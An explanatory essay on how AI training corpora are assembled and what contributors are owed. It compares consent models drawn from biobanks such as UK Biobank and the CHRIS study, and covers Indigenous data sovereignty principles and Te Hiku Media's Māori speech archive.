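# Training data given willingly: consent, shared benefits and who shapes the model

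## What a training corpus is and how people come to be in it

A training corpus is the collection of text, speech, images or ratings from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. Nearly all of it comes from people who wrote the pages, recorded the speech, took the photographs or judged which of two answers was better. Developers took most of it without asking. A smaller group, working in universities, Indigenous organisations and volunteer projects, tries to build corpora from what people knowingly give, and its members disagree about what they owe those people. A "contributor" is anyone whose words, voice, images or judgements enter a corpus, including the many who don't know they are in one.

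### Two stages of training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts its internal numbers when the prediction is wrong. Nobody labels or explains the text. With enough text, the model learns grammar and many facts and styles. In *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, Jernite, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) describe the aim as learning "general" properties of a language that will then be useful for many specific tasks.

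That aim explains the size of the collections. Google trained BERT, an early language model, on 3.3 billion words. In 2022 its sister company DeepMind presented Chinchilla, trained on more than 1.4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A novelist's million published words would make up about a millionth of a corpus that big.

Post-training follows pretraining, uses far less data, and teaches the model how to answer. For some of the data, a person writes a question and a good reply, and the model learns to imitate the reply. For the rest, a person picks the better of two answers to the same question or scores a single answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. These comparisons and scores are called preference data. One team of raters can supply an entire preference dataset, so a single rater may have much more influence on post-training than a single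 writer has on pretraining.

### What people contribute, and how it arrives

People contribute writing of every sort, including books, forum posts and software code, as well as recorded speech, photographs, logs of their own conversations with chatbots, and the ratings just described. This material reaches a developer by three main routes, which differ in how much the contributor knows.

Scraping means using software to copy web pages automatically. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of pages, is the best-known result, and many other corpora are filtered versions of it. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025), a report from the French computing institute Inria, describes the practice as systematic, indiscriminate and unilateral. It cites an examination of CommonPool, a scraped image dataset, that found identity documents, CVs and personal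 details of children.

A developer can also get people's posts from a platform that already holds them. Reddit has sold such data to Google, and xAI and LinkedIn have used posts from their own networks. Users generally own the copyright in what they post, but they license it to the platform when they accept its terms, so the platform can later make a deal with a developer without asking them.

People also give data on purpose. For example, a volunteer reads sentences aloud for a speech collection, or a clinician writes example answers for a fee. Paid work fits this category imperfectly, because a worker can know that she is labelling pictures without knowing what the labels are for.

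### What counts as consent

Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), an organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove that consent was given. The law defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains each of these four conditions in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

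Consent is freely given only if the person can refuse, or withdraw later, without suffering for it. The European Commission gives the example of a film-streaming company that also asks customers about their political beliefs. A customer may think she has to answer to get the film, so her answer is not freely given. Regulators also presume that consent is not free when a company makes it a non-negotiable part of its terms. The company cannot defend itself by saying that a competitor offers an equivalent service without requiring consent.

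Consent is specific only if it is given for a stated purpose, and a new purpose requires new consent. "Future research" alone is usually too vague a purpose. A request to use someone's posts just "for AI training" seems open to the same objection.

Informed consent requires that people know at least who is asking, for what purpose, which data are involved and that they can withdraw. The request must also name every organisation that will rely on the consent, but the compiler of a dataset that anyone may download cannot list its future users.

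The last condition, that consent be unambiguous, requires a deliberate act. Silence, scrolling down a page and leaving a pre-ticked box ticked do not count.

This is a demanding standard, but developers can often avoid it because consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. AI companies often rely on "legitimate interest", which requires a company to weigh its own purpose against people's rights but not to get their permission. Lawyers have disputed whether this ground covers training. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the EU's member states agreed on 21 October 2026 to write into the GDPR that it does. This is a negotiating position, not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The governments rejected a narrower definition of personal data, though, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance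 on Digital Omnibus*. In *AI* (2026), a statement from his privacy campaign group noyb, Max Schrems calls the training clause "digital expropriation". People would keep a right to object in some cases, but the company would not have to ask them, so they would have to find out about the use of their data themselves.

An opt-in system adds a person's data to a corpus only if they agree, while an opt-out system adds it unless they object. EU copyright law uses opt-out for commercial text and data mining. A developer with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. Many websites make this reservation in a file called robots.txt, which lists crawlers that should keep away. The site's owner writes this file, not the people who post on the site. Under the GDPR, failing to opt out does not count as consent.

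A copyright licence is permission to reuse a work, given by whoever holds the rights in it. A photographer who released a picture in 2010 under a Creative Commons licence, a standard form that lets anyone reuse a work on stated conditions, allowed a great deal of copying. But she did not specifically agree to its use in image generators, and the person in the picture did not agree to anything. People also confuse the licence on a collection with the licences on the works in it. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, give the example of Dolma, a large text collection that many people believe to be openly licensed. Its compilers were able to put an open licence on the collection as a whole, but that did not change the rights in the individual texts.

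Terms of service are a contract for using a website. Accepting them as a whole may well give the platform a copyright licence, but it does not amount to consent, because the European Data Protection Board says a request for consent must be separate from other terms.

### Why corpora are hard cases

Even if a developer asked everyone for permission, the answers would raise problems, partly because nobody knows how the data will be used in future. Pretraining is meant to produce general ability, so its purpose is open-ended by design. A forum post about a knee operation could help to train a medical assistant, an insurer's claims tool or a companion app. Medical researchers faced this problem earlier with stored blood and tissue. They responded with either broad consent, which is one permission for a range of later uses under stated oversight, or dynamic consent, which gives people a continuing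 channel for changing their choices.

Text also concerns people other than its author, such as the mother in a memoir or the boss in a chat log. Jernite and colleagues list "data subjects", the people whom a text is about, separately from "data creators", and a creator's consent does not count as the subject's. Removing names offers limited protection because most longer texts are unique, so a simple search on a sentence can lead back to the person who wrote it.

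Text is also hard to withdraw once it is in a corpus. A steward, the body that holds a corpus and decides who may use it, can delete a record from its own copy. Jernite and colleagues argue that this means little unless the steward has also kept users from making and sharing their own copies. Baack and colleagues add that withdrawal can hamper science, because researchers cannot be sure of working with an identical dataset if contributors can leave at any time. Removing a text's influence from a trained model is harder still, because what the model learned from that text is spread across its internal numbers together with what it learned from everything else. Constantin and colleagues call this kind of removal, known as "unlearning", impossible. That is too strong, since partial remedies exist, but no developer can simply take a contributor's text out of a trained model.

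### The reluctant contributor

For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers for about an hour each. Based on these interviews, they describe the "reluctant data contributor", someone who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had enough information and a choice.

The clearest example is Sabrina (all names are pseudonyms), a volunteer moderator on a platform whose discussions are used to train language models. She knows about this use because she is also a researcher. "I'm a reluctant participant in this," she told the interviewers. Her only options were to accept the use of her work or leave a community that means a lot to her.

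Other interviewees found that the work they had agreed to was different from what they expected. Fiona took a paid job moderating content after recruiters showed her samples and called the work slightly challenging. The videos turned out to come from the war in her home country, and she did not realise that her work was training an AI system. Katie labelled images on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, until a set of border-crossing photographs made her wonder who wanted the labels. She said that most workers skip long consent documents because for them time is money.

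Falen, a mental-health specialist who labels therapy sessions for an AI company, was by contrast glad to do the work. She knew what it was for, and she could exchange any session she found too distressing for another.

Twelve interviews cannot show how common reluctance is. Ajmani and colleagues recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and moderator forums, where people with grievances are easier to find, and they did not test whether anyone would withdraw if given the chance. The interviewees were also guessing when they said that less informed contributors would refuse if they knew more. But Sabrina's case alone refutes the common inference that someone who keeps posting must be content with what happens to the posts. None of the twelve described feeling reluctant about studies or design workshops they had joined deliberately, so their reluctance was not a general dislike of AI research.

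### How developers assemble corpora in 2026

Baack and colleagues note that Google and Meta were fairly open about the data behind earlier models such as T5 and the first LLaMA, but that companies have since said much less, partly for fear of lawsuits. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, the official template has several headings, including public datasets, licensed private data and scraped web content.

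Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with limited results so far. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin (AIAL) had graded 38 summaries by that week. Its report *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that most developers acknowledged using well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but did not give the version, and that none listed the particular websites it had crawled. In its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab has since found 80 summaries and believes another 46 models should have one but don't. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. The top marks go to small models from the French company Pleias.

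These grades measure disclosure, not permission. As far as outsiders can tell, a typical large corpus still consists mainly of scraped web text, plus platform data, licensed archives and a much smaller amount of text that paid workers write or rate. Pleias's Common Corpus instead gathers openly licensed and out-of-copyright text. This mostly settles the copyright question, but a licence doesn't establish that the writer consented to AI training.

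### Four views of what contributors are owed

People who want to do better than this start from different ideas of the debt.

- Individual consent: each person should decide whether, and for what, a developer may use their data.
- Community authority: where language or knowledge belongs to a group, the group or the people it chooses should decide.
- An open commons: contributors should pool what they have for anyone to use, under rules that their community makes and enforces.
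- A share of the returns: those who gave the data should get back part of the value that others make from it, in money or in some other form.

The views part over four questions, and on each there is evidence.

- Does the way of asking change who agrees and who stays?
- Whose values and style does a model learn when some groups contribute more than others?
- Which promises can a steward still keep once a developer has trained a model on the data?
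- What has made people stop trusting earlier collections?

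## The case for asking each person: one broad permission or continuing choice

If each person should decide what happens to her own words, someone has to ask her, and it is hard to ask about uses that nobody has thought of yet. Medical researchers have had to ask such questions for biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records that scientists use for many years.

In an ordinary clinical trial, a doctor explains one study and its risks, and the patient agrees to that study or refuses. This approach works badly for biobanks. As Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues note in *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (2019), scientists may reuse stored samples in dozens or hundreds of projects a year, most of them not yet planned when the volunteers gave blood. Asking again for each project would be expensive, people would tire of answering, and losing those who didn't reply could bias the results.

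Broad consent gets round this by asking volunteers for permission once and leaving other people to decide which projects it covers. Dynamic consent does so by letting volunteers follow the research and change their choices, usually on a website. One large study of each kind has run for well over a decade.

### One broad permission: UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a charity that holds samples and health data from half a million people in England, Scotland and Wales, who joined between 2006 and 2010. It found and invited people aged 40 to 69 through National Health Service (NHS) records, using only basic details such as name, address, date of birth and doctor's practice. UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010) compared taking part to giving blood for transfusions, because other people would get the benefit.

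Those who were interested came to an assessment centre for two or three hours. Under UK Biobank's consent procedure, each volunteer read a summary of the leaflet on a touchscreen, could question the staff, and then touched "I agree" or "I disagree" beside the seven statements in the *Consent Form* (2006). By agreeing, she let UK Biobank store her blood and urine, follow her medical records and use all of it for "health-related research purposes", even after she died or lost mental capacity. She gave up all rights in the samples and accepted that she would learn almost none of her results and would earn nothing if a company developed a treatment from the research.

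UK Biobank let volunteers skip questions they disliked or decline to give saliva, but it did not let them choose which types of research to allow. Someone who wanted to help only with cancer research had to accept all the other types or stay out.

From then on, other people make the decisions. UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2022) require every applicant to be a genuine researcher doing health-related research in the public interest. Companies and universities, British or foreign, apply on the same terms. Staff first check who the researcher is, where she works and what she has published. She then sends a summary for lay readers, her research question, an outline of her methods and the names of everyone on the project. UK Biobank accepts fairly broad aims but warns that a proposal "to study anything about everything" will fail.

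UK Biobank's own scientists approve ordinary applications for data, and the Access Sub-Committee, which a board member chairs, then sees them on a list for information. The sub-committee decides on an application itself if the staff want to refuse it or if it raises an unusual or contentious issue. It also considers every request for samples, because samples run out, and every request to contact participants again. If its members are not unanimous, the board decides. Successful applicants pay a fee that covers costs and sign a contract that forbids them to identify anyone. They must also publish their findings and return their results so that others can use them.

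The quality of this review depends on what the reviewers know. medConfidential (2026), a British campaign group for medical privacy, complains that the 2025 application form has too few questions. Applicants are asked to confirm that they intend to do health-related research, defined as "any research which ultimately aims to improve human health", and the available answers are "Yes" and "Not Sure". The 2022 rules also required a scientific rationale, so reviewers had more information than that answer. Still, almost any research by a well-meaning applicant would meet that definition.

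Ethics oversight works at the level of the whole biobank. An NHS research ethics committee approved UK Biobank as a "research tissue bank" in 2011 and, according to UK Biobank's *Ethics* page, renewed the approval in 2016 and 2021, with the next renewal due in 2026. Most researchers can work under this approval without separate ethical clearance. Under its remit (UK Biobank, 2025), an Ethics Advisory Committee also advises on whether the biobank's activities fit what participants consented to, but the board makes the final decision.

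A participant who wants to leave UK Biobank can choose among three levels of withdrawal. "No further contact" stops the letters but lets UK Biobank keep collecting her health records. "No further access" also stops the collecting, but researchers may keep using what was already collected. "No further use" also ends researchers' use of her data and samples. UK Biobank warned in its 2010 leaflet that even then, staff might not be able to trace every sample they had sent out and could not remove her data from finished analyses. On its current page for participants, UK Biobank promises to destroy all the information and samples she gave, and reports that very few people have withdrawn.

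These points make a serious case for broad consent. The volunteer gives one afternoon and a signature, and scientists can then pursue questions that nobody had thought of in 2006. Because staff ask for consent only once, they can do it in person and answer questions. And the volunteer's permission doesn't lapse if she moves house or stops reading her email.

Broad permission does not guarantee that research will follow. UK Biobank volunteers agreed long ago to the use of their medical records, but the government did not approve researchers' access to coded data from family doctors until February 2026, as Digital Health reports in *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026).

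### Continuing choice: the CHRIS study

The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study has used dynamic consent since it began in 2011. It follows the health of people in the Val Venosta, a rural and mostly German-speaking valley in northern Italy, and had recruited 13,393 adults by 2018. The researchers chose dynamic consent partly because a 2003 Italian privacy law required specific consent, and renewed consent for new studies. They thought that asking everyone again for each new study would be too expensive, and that broad consent would suit neither the law nor the sensitivity of the data, which included family trees, psychiatric history and drug use. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues describe their approach in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (2022).

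A prospective participant first gets a letter, a brochure and a one-page summary. At the study centre she watches a film and talks to an assistant. The film replaced a spoken explanation after about six months and cut the time assistants spent explaining from about 20 minutes to five. The assistants thought people understood the study better with the film, though this was their impression, not a test result.

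She then answers twelve questions on a screen, and must say yes to some of them to join. She has to agree to the tests, the storage of her data and samples, and the drawing up of family trees, and accept that she will make no money from the study. If she says no to any of these, an assistant explains why it is needed, and she can reconsider.

She can answer the other questions as she chooses, and change her answers at any time by phone or on a personal page called MyCHRIS. She decides whether the team may share her coded data with named research partners, and whether it may share them through databases open to scientists generally. She also decides whether the team may contact her again and whether it should tell her about findings on her own health. She can ask to hear only about findings she could act on or those that might matter to her relatives. She also chooses whether her data and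 samples should still be used for research, anonymised or destroyed if she dies or loses capacity.

After the visit, the researchers keep her informed through newsletters, a website, the local press and public talks, in German or Italian as she prefers. When a new kind of genetic study made them rethink how to report results to individuals, they consulted participants and then changed the choices on offer, writing a more detailed question that lists four types of result with an example disease for each.

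Of the 13,389 people in Mascalzoni and colleagues' table, almost all agreed to sharing with partners (99.7%), sharing through databases (98.6%) and further contact (99.7%). They were more divided about what should happen if they died or became incapacitated, with 86.5% choosing continued research, 8.7% anonymisation and 4.9% destruction.

Between 2011 and 2018, only 22 participants, or about one in 600, changed a choice. Most often they changed what they wanted to hear about their own results. Half of the changes came within 18 days of the original consent, which looks more like second thoughts after the visit than a response to anything researchers did later.

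Mascalzoni and colleagues expect more changes as the study grows and shares more data, and they report that participants valued being able to change their choices even if they didn't do it. The 22 alone therefore don't show that dynamic consent is unnecessary.

Participants' first answers matter more than their later changes. More than 1,800 people, over one in eight, wanted something other than continued research after their death or incapacity. UK Biobank would have required all of them to accept continued research or not join. Mascalzoni and colleagues suggest that some participants might never have joined, or would have left, without such options. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the CHRIS figures because the study had no comparison group with a different form.

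CHRIS also offers less control than the phrase "dynamic consent" may suggest. A participant agrees in advance to research in four broad areas: heart disease, neurology, metabolism and cancer. She does not vote on each project. In effect, she gives a broad permission with several settings she can change, and she is kept well informed.

### Is broad consent a blank cheque?

Critics compare broad consent to a blank cheque. They argue that consent has to be informed, and that volunteers cannot be informed about studies that do not yet exist. Regulators have sometimes agreed. Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues recount in *Dynamic Consent* (2017) how Sweden's data protection authority temporarily suspended LifeGene, a population biobank that had already recruited many people, because it thought broad consent did not describe the research well enough.

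The usual reply is that the volunteer agrees to a framework. As the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics (2016) at Uppsala University puts it, researchers can tell her the rules that will govern the research even when they cannot describe the research itself. She can know who will decide, for what purposes, and how to withdraw.

Mikkelsen and colleagues also compare the risks of drug trials and biobanks. In a drug trial, the danger comes from the drug being tested, so the patient needs to hear about that particular trial. In a biobank, the main danger is that personal information leaks, and this depends on how the biobank stores and shares its data, whatever the project. Staff can explain that risk at the start, and repeated requests about separate studies might even distract people from it.

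The reply about frameworks is only partly convincing, because a framework can change too.

Volunteers who read the 2010 leaflet learned that an independent Ethics and Governance Council would monitor UK Biobank. That council closed in 2017, and a committee inside UK Biobank replaced it the next year. Nobody asked the half a million participants whether they minded the change, though the new committee may do the job just as well.

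A dispute about stored tissue tested how much a single consent covers. Hospitals often keep tissue from biopsies, and UK Biobank wanted to know whether permission to use medical records also covered that tissue. The regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, thought further consent might be necessary. The consent form did not mention such tissue, and about half of the respondents to a UK Biobank survey had not realised that their records might include any. The regulator thought consent should ensure that people are not surprised by what happens to their contributions.

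For *The research relationship*, Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025) held 12 focus groups with 94 UK Biobank participants between November 2022 and August 2023. Some had forgotten that they had given access to their records, but they still did not want a new consent form. They thought that repeated requests would waste money and drive people away, and that UK Biobank was better placed than they were to judge research. "Choose your researchers carefully and let them get on with it," one said. Thompson and colleagues conclude that participants treat consent as the "opening act" of a relationship, which the biobank must then maintain through communication and visible good conduct.

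This is good evidence that some well-informed participants do not feel they gave unlimited permission, but weaker evidence about the other half a million. The people in the groups had volunteered again, without pay, and were probably among the keenest. A member of UK Biobank's staff attended every session, and two of the paper's authors work there. Participants also said their confidence rested partly on the absence of any scandal. They said this before April 2026, when participants' data turned up for sale on Chinese shopping sites, as BioNews reports in *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*.

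### Who should do the judging?

Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg, who support broad consent, argue in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research* (2013) that dynamic consent turns ethical review into a task for individuals. A participant responding to a phone notification lacks an ethics committee's time, training and duty to consider everyone a project might affect. Steinsbekk and his colleagues also fear that frequent personal contact will encourage the "therapeutic misconception", in which people mistake research for their own medical care.

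Commenting on that paper, the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics (2013) noted that researchers could come and go as they liked, while hundreds of thousands of participants would be gatekeepers for the rest of their lives. Soulier, in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2019), objects on political grounds that public responsibility is reduced to many private clicks and nobody deliberates about the common good.

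Mascalzoni and colleagues reply that this misdescribes what they do. CHRIS has its own governance and access rules, participants choose within those limits, and nobody has to respond to a constant flow of requests. The reply works for CHRIS because CHRIS does not ask participants about every project, but it would not help a biobank that did.

Bruns and Winkler (2024) argue in *Dynamic consent* that broad consent is compatible with a website that keeps people informed. They consider dynamic consent a real alternative only if participants approve or refuse each study, and they reject two arguments for giving participants this choice.

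Even if people need more information, a biobank can tell them about every study without asking permission for each one, and anyone who dislikes what she reads can withdraw. And if broad consent could never be informed enough, a biobank would have to turn away people who sincerely want to give it.

The other argument is that people deserve more control. Bruns and Winkler respond with an invented donor, Melvin, who lets study A use his genetic data but refuses study B. He may have chosen on a whim, pressed the wrong button, or refused study B because a woman leads it. They argue that respecting autonomy means respecting choices that express some reflection, and that a system that acts on every click doesn't distinguish those choices from prejudice.

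Melvin could also refuse to join the biobank for a bad reason, and Bruns and Winkler would let him. They accept that their point raises a difficulty for informed consent in general, but they still need to explain why a bad motive matters when he refuses one study and not when he refuses all of them. The loss to science might be a reason, but then their argument would rest on that loss and no longer on autonomy.

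They also suggest that an opt-out system could be justified for health data, given the public benefit of medical research. The use of web text is already close to an opt-out system, and a developer might defend it with the same argument. The developer would then have to show a comparable public benefit, which is harder for a customer-service chatbot than for research into dementia.

Participants can also have a voice without each being sent every decision. Our Future Health's *The Access Board* describes how this newer British health study includes participants and members of the public alongside experts on the board that approves research.

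### Broad, but deep

Mikkelsen and colleagues offer the most careful defence of broad consent, partly because they admit its flaws. They set three tests: people must understand the relevant risks and benefits, be able to judge whether the research fits their values, and be protected for as long as they participate, with a real chance to reconsider.

They conclude that ordinary broad consent passes only the test about risk. "Health-related research" is too vague to tell a person whether scientists will do something she objects to, and after ten years without contact she may have forgotten that she can withdraw. UK Biobank's survey supports the point about forgetting, since some respondents did not recall giving access to their medical records.

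Mikkelsen and colleagues would make broad consent "deep" by adding two obligations. Reviewers would have to check, separately from all other ethical questions, that each project falls within what participants agreed to, so the original consent form must name the core values that guide decisions and any research that is ruled out. The biobank would also have to send all participants regular news, perhaps once a year, about recent results and newly approved projects, and it would lose its permission if it stopped.

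UK Biobank already does part of this by publishing summaries of approved projects, sending newsletters and holding meetings. But its consent form lists no excluded research, and the permission would remain in force even if the newsletters stopped.

Two other designs try to give people more say at the outset. Under tiered consent, a person accepts or refuses broad categories of use, such as cancer research or commercial research. Under meta-consent, she chooses how she wants to be asked about each category. She might approve all public health research in advance but choose to decide case by case about anything with military uses.

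Mikkelsen and colleagues doubt that the categories will work. Universities and companies often run projects together, so "public" and "private" research are hard to separate. Ticking a category also doesn't record a person's reasons for choosing it. They imagine a woman who agrees to cancer research assuming it will never involve cloning human tissue. If cloning later becomes a standard technique in the field, the biobank will use her samples for it on the basis of that agreement.

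They acknowledge that, under their own proposal, a scope definite enough to protect people will also block some worthwhile research, and that reviewers will still sometimes approve a project that a particular participant would have refused.

### Ten years of letters

Suppose Ingrid has copies of the letters she wrote to her brother over ten years, and she offers them to a university archive that is building a training corpus. Later, a company wants to use the corpus for a customer-service chatbot. Then a developer invents a kind of model that can closely imitate a person's writing after seeing a few pages of it. The table shows what the archive would ask Ingrid under each design. "Study-by-study consent" means dynamic consent in Bruns and Winkler's strict sense.

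| Design | Day one | The company seeks access | The new kind of model appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad consent | "May we keep your letters and let developers whom our committee approves train models on them, for the purposes on this page?" | No question. The committee decides. If the consent is deep, the archive tells her in its yearly letter. | No question if the committee finds that the model fits the stated purposes. Otherwise: "May we extend your permission to this?" |
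| Tiered consent | "Which of these will you allow: language research, teaching tools, commercial products?" | No question. The archive looks up her answer on commercial products. | No question if the model fits a category. Otherwise: "We have added a category. Will you allow it?" |
| Meta-consent | "For each kind of use, do you want to say yes now, say no now, or decide each time?" | "Will you allow this company?", but only if she chose to decide each time. | "How would you like us to ask you about this kind of use?" |
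| Dynamic consent, as in CHRIS | "May we keep your letters for these purposes? May we share them with partners, or more widely? What should we do with them after your death?" | No question if her settings allow it. She can read about the company on her page and change the settings. | "Here is what has changed. Do you want to change your choices?" |
| Study-by-study consent | "May we keep your letters and contact you each time someone wants to use them?" | "This company wants to train a chatbot on your letters. Yes or no?" | "This developer wants to train a model that can imitate a writer. Yes or no?" |

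If Ingrid doesn't answer, her letters stay in use under broad consent but are left out under study-by-study consent. If 100,000 people gave letters and 40 developers a year asked for them, the archive would send out four million requests annually, and Ingrid would get one about every nine days. She would probably stop reading them. The corpus would then shrink to the letters of people who enjoy answering such messages, whether or not the others objected.

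Letters are likely to outlast their writer, and she cannot answer after her death. This is a strong reason for the archive to copy the CHRIS question about death, whatever else it does.

The biobanks' experience applies less well to the question of purpose. "Health" is vague, but most volunteers can picture what they are supporting and approve of it. "Training language models" covers a spelling checker, a tutor and a machine for writing personalised advertising. An archive that asked Ingrid for one permission that broad would come much closer than UK Biobank did to asking for unlimited consent. Deep broad consent would require the archive to list purposes and exclusions and bind developers to them by contract, which is awkward when the developer wants a model that can do nearly anything.

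For an archive in the EU, a broad permission for future developers would also not meet the GDPR's conditions for specific and informed consent. UK Biobank calls consent the cornerstone of its work but relies mainly on another legal ground for handling personal data. The archive could do the same and treat its agreement with Ingrid as a promise that goes beyond what the law requires. Study-by-study consent fits the legal definition more easily, since each request can name the company and the purpose.

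Timing also matters more for a model than for a medical study. UK Biobank licenses its data for three years at first and can refuse an extension. The archive could end the company's licence too, but the chatbot would keep what it had learned from the letters. Ingrid's choice therefore matters most before training starts, so the archive should at least tell her about a planned use early enough for her to withdraw. A yearly letter that arrives after the training run would be too late. A notice a month beforehand, with silence counting as permission to go ahead under her original consent, would take little effort and preserve most of what study-by-study consent offers.

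None of these designs includes asking her brother for permission, even though the letters discuss his divorce and his drinking and quote things he told her in confidence.

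## The case for community authority over data

Ingrid can consent to the use of her own words, but her consent doesn't cover what her letters reveal about her brother. Most writing about people has the same problem, and the obvious remedies work badly.

The archive might be unable to ask everyone the letters mention, because ten years of family letters might name two hundred people, some of them dead and many impossible to find. If it deleted the names, anyone who knows Ingrid would still know who "my brother" is. If it let everyone who appears in a text forbid its use, a woman who had written about a violent marriage would need her former husband's permission to contribute her own story.

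Writers have generally not needed permission to publish accounts of their own lives, because people should be free to tell others what happened to them. That reason counts for much less when a customer-service chatbot is trained on Ingrid's letters, which doesn't help her tell anyone anything. Her brother's claim is limited too, since he may lose very little if the chatbot never repeats his secrets. Ingrid's signature alone does nothing to protect him. A general rule, for example that the archive removes anything told in confidence, would do so without giving him a veto, which would be too much, but someone other than Ingrid and the company has to write it.

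A contribution of data can also affect people who aren't named in it. Someone who gives a DNA sample reveals a good deal about her relatives. When enough members of a group share their data, companies can make good guesses about the members who refused. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists this ability to infer things about groups as one of the limits of individual data rights. Clearer consent forms and more frequent reminders can't fix this, because the person who signs is not the only one at risk.

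### Data that belong to a people

Indigenous peoples make a stronger claim than Ingrid's brother could. They hold that some data belongs to a people from the start, so no single member has the right to give that data away. This claim is usually called Indigenous data sovereignty. Its supporters often cite Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), which affirms a people's right to control its cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions and genetic resources.

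Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, call genealogical knowledge *whakapapa*, and many consider it sacred. It connects living people to their ancestors and to particular mountains and rivers. A Māori woman who uploads her whakapapa to a genealogy website also uploads her cousins', and her decision will affect her grandchildren.

Māori make a similar argument about their language, and much of its force comes from their history. From 1867 the law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and teachers shamed or beat children who spoke Māori. After many Māori moved to the cities, the share who spoke the language fell from 90% to 12% within a generation, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Early colonial officials also counted the tribes, partly to see how well assimilation was working. So when companies such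 as Duolingo began looking for Māori speakers to record, some Māori saw a repeat of colonization. "It's just like taking our land and selling it back to us," said Keoni Mahelona, a native Hawaiian who works on Māori language technology. Ruckstuhl makes the comparison in legal terms. Colonists treated land as *terra nullius*, belonging to nobody and so free to take, and she argues that data is now treated the same way, as *datum nullius*.

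Misuse can also hurt the whole group, as the Havasupai of Arizona learned when scientists used their blood samples in ways they had not agreed to. The group's members reason that if the group bears the harm, the group should decide, just as all the co-owners of a house must agree to sell it.

The comparison with a house is imperfect. A buyer who takes a house leaves the family without one, but a community still has its language after a company records a hundred speakers, so a critic could say that nobody has lost anything. The community could, however, lose influence over what happens next. For instance, each tribe has its own accent and idioms, and a popular app that teaches one standard version could crowd out the rest. That loss is real, but it is harder to measure than a missing house and depends on what the company does with the recordings.

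### What the principles ask of someone building a corpus

Indigenous organisations have turned these arguments into several sets of principles. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the best known, CARE, in 2019 to balance the FAIR principles. Scientists who follow FAIR try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, with no particular attention to whose data they are. If a university team wanted to record a people's language, CARE would require four things of it.

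- **Collective benefit.** The people as a whole must gain from the corpus. The team should work out before recording what they will get, such as teaching tools or a searchable archive.
- **Authority to control.** The people's own governing bodies decide whether the project goes ahead and who may use the recordings later.
- **Responsibility.** The team must keep explaining how it uses the data, and help members of the community learn to do the technical work themselves.
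- **Ethics.** The team must weigh harms and benefits by the community's values as well as its own, and think about uses that may come long after the project ends.

The OCAP principles of First Nations in Canada are older and more definite. A First Nation collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns her personal information (ownership). It controls every stage of a project, from planning to publication (control). It can access data about itself wherever they are held (access), and it physically holds them (possession). Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, describes the result as a separate sphere of data management outside the Crown's jurisdiction.

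Possession would change the university team's work most. The recordings would sit on servers that the First Nation owns or controls, and a developer would have to access them there. Āhau, a Māori company, has built something close to this for genealogies. Families record them in a free app that encrypts the information on their own devices or their kinship group's computer, and the company keeps no copy. By contrast, the Library of Congress holds wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 of the Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America. The Passamaquoddy have attached digital labels that state their conditions for access and use, but Kukutai notes that such labels have no legal force.

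Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, approved its charter in April 2016. Its six principles are authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. A team that followed them would record where each item came from and why it was collected, store the data in New Zealand where possible, and train Māori staff. It would also avoid analyses that blame or stigmatise Māori. Under the principles as quoted in *Respectful Handling of Data*, a set of course notes, consent should be free, prior and informed, and "less defined types of consent shall be balanced by stronger governance arrangements". This is a sensible answer to the dispute over broad consent, because it requires more of the people in charge when the permission is vaguer.

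The network also holds that individuals' rights must be balanced against those of their group, and that the group's rights will sometimes prevail. CARE and OCAP also support group authority over data. None of these three sets of principles is a statute. New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy, so Kukutai concludes that Māori communities may themselves be the best defence against misuse.

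### How Te Hiku Media built its corpus

Te Hiku Media is a radio station and technology charity in Kaitaia, a poor rural town. It belongs collectively to five *iwi* (tribes) of New Zealand's far north. Over two decades of broadcasting, it had built a large archive of speech, including a recording of a woman born in the late nineteenth century who spoke a Māori that colonisation had barely changed. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, wanted to put the archive online, partly because 84% of the five tribes' members live elsewhere. The tribes agreed. Jones and Mahelona, who ran the technology, didn't want to give Facebook or YouTube rights to the recordings, so Te Hiku launched its own platform in 2014.

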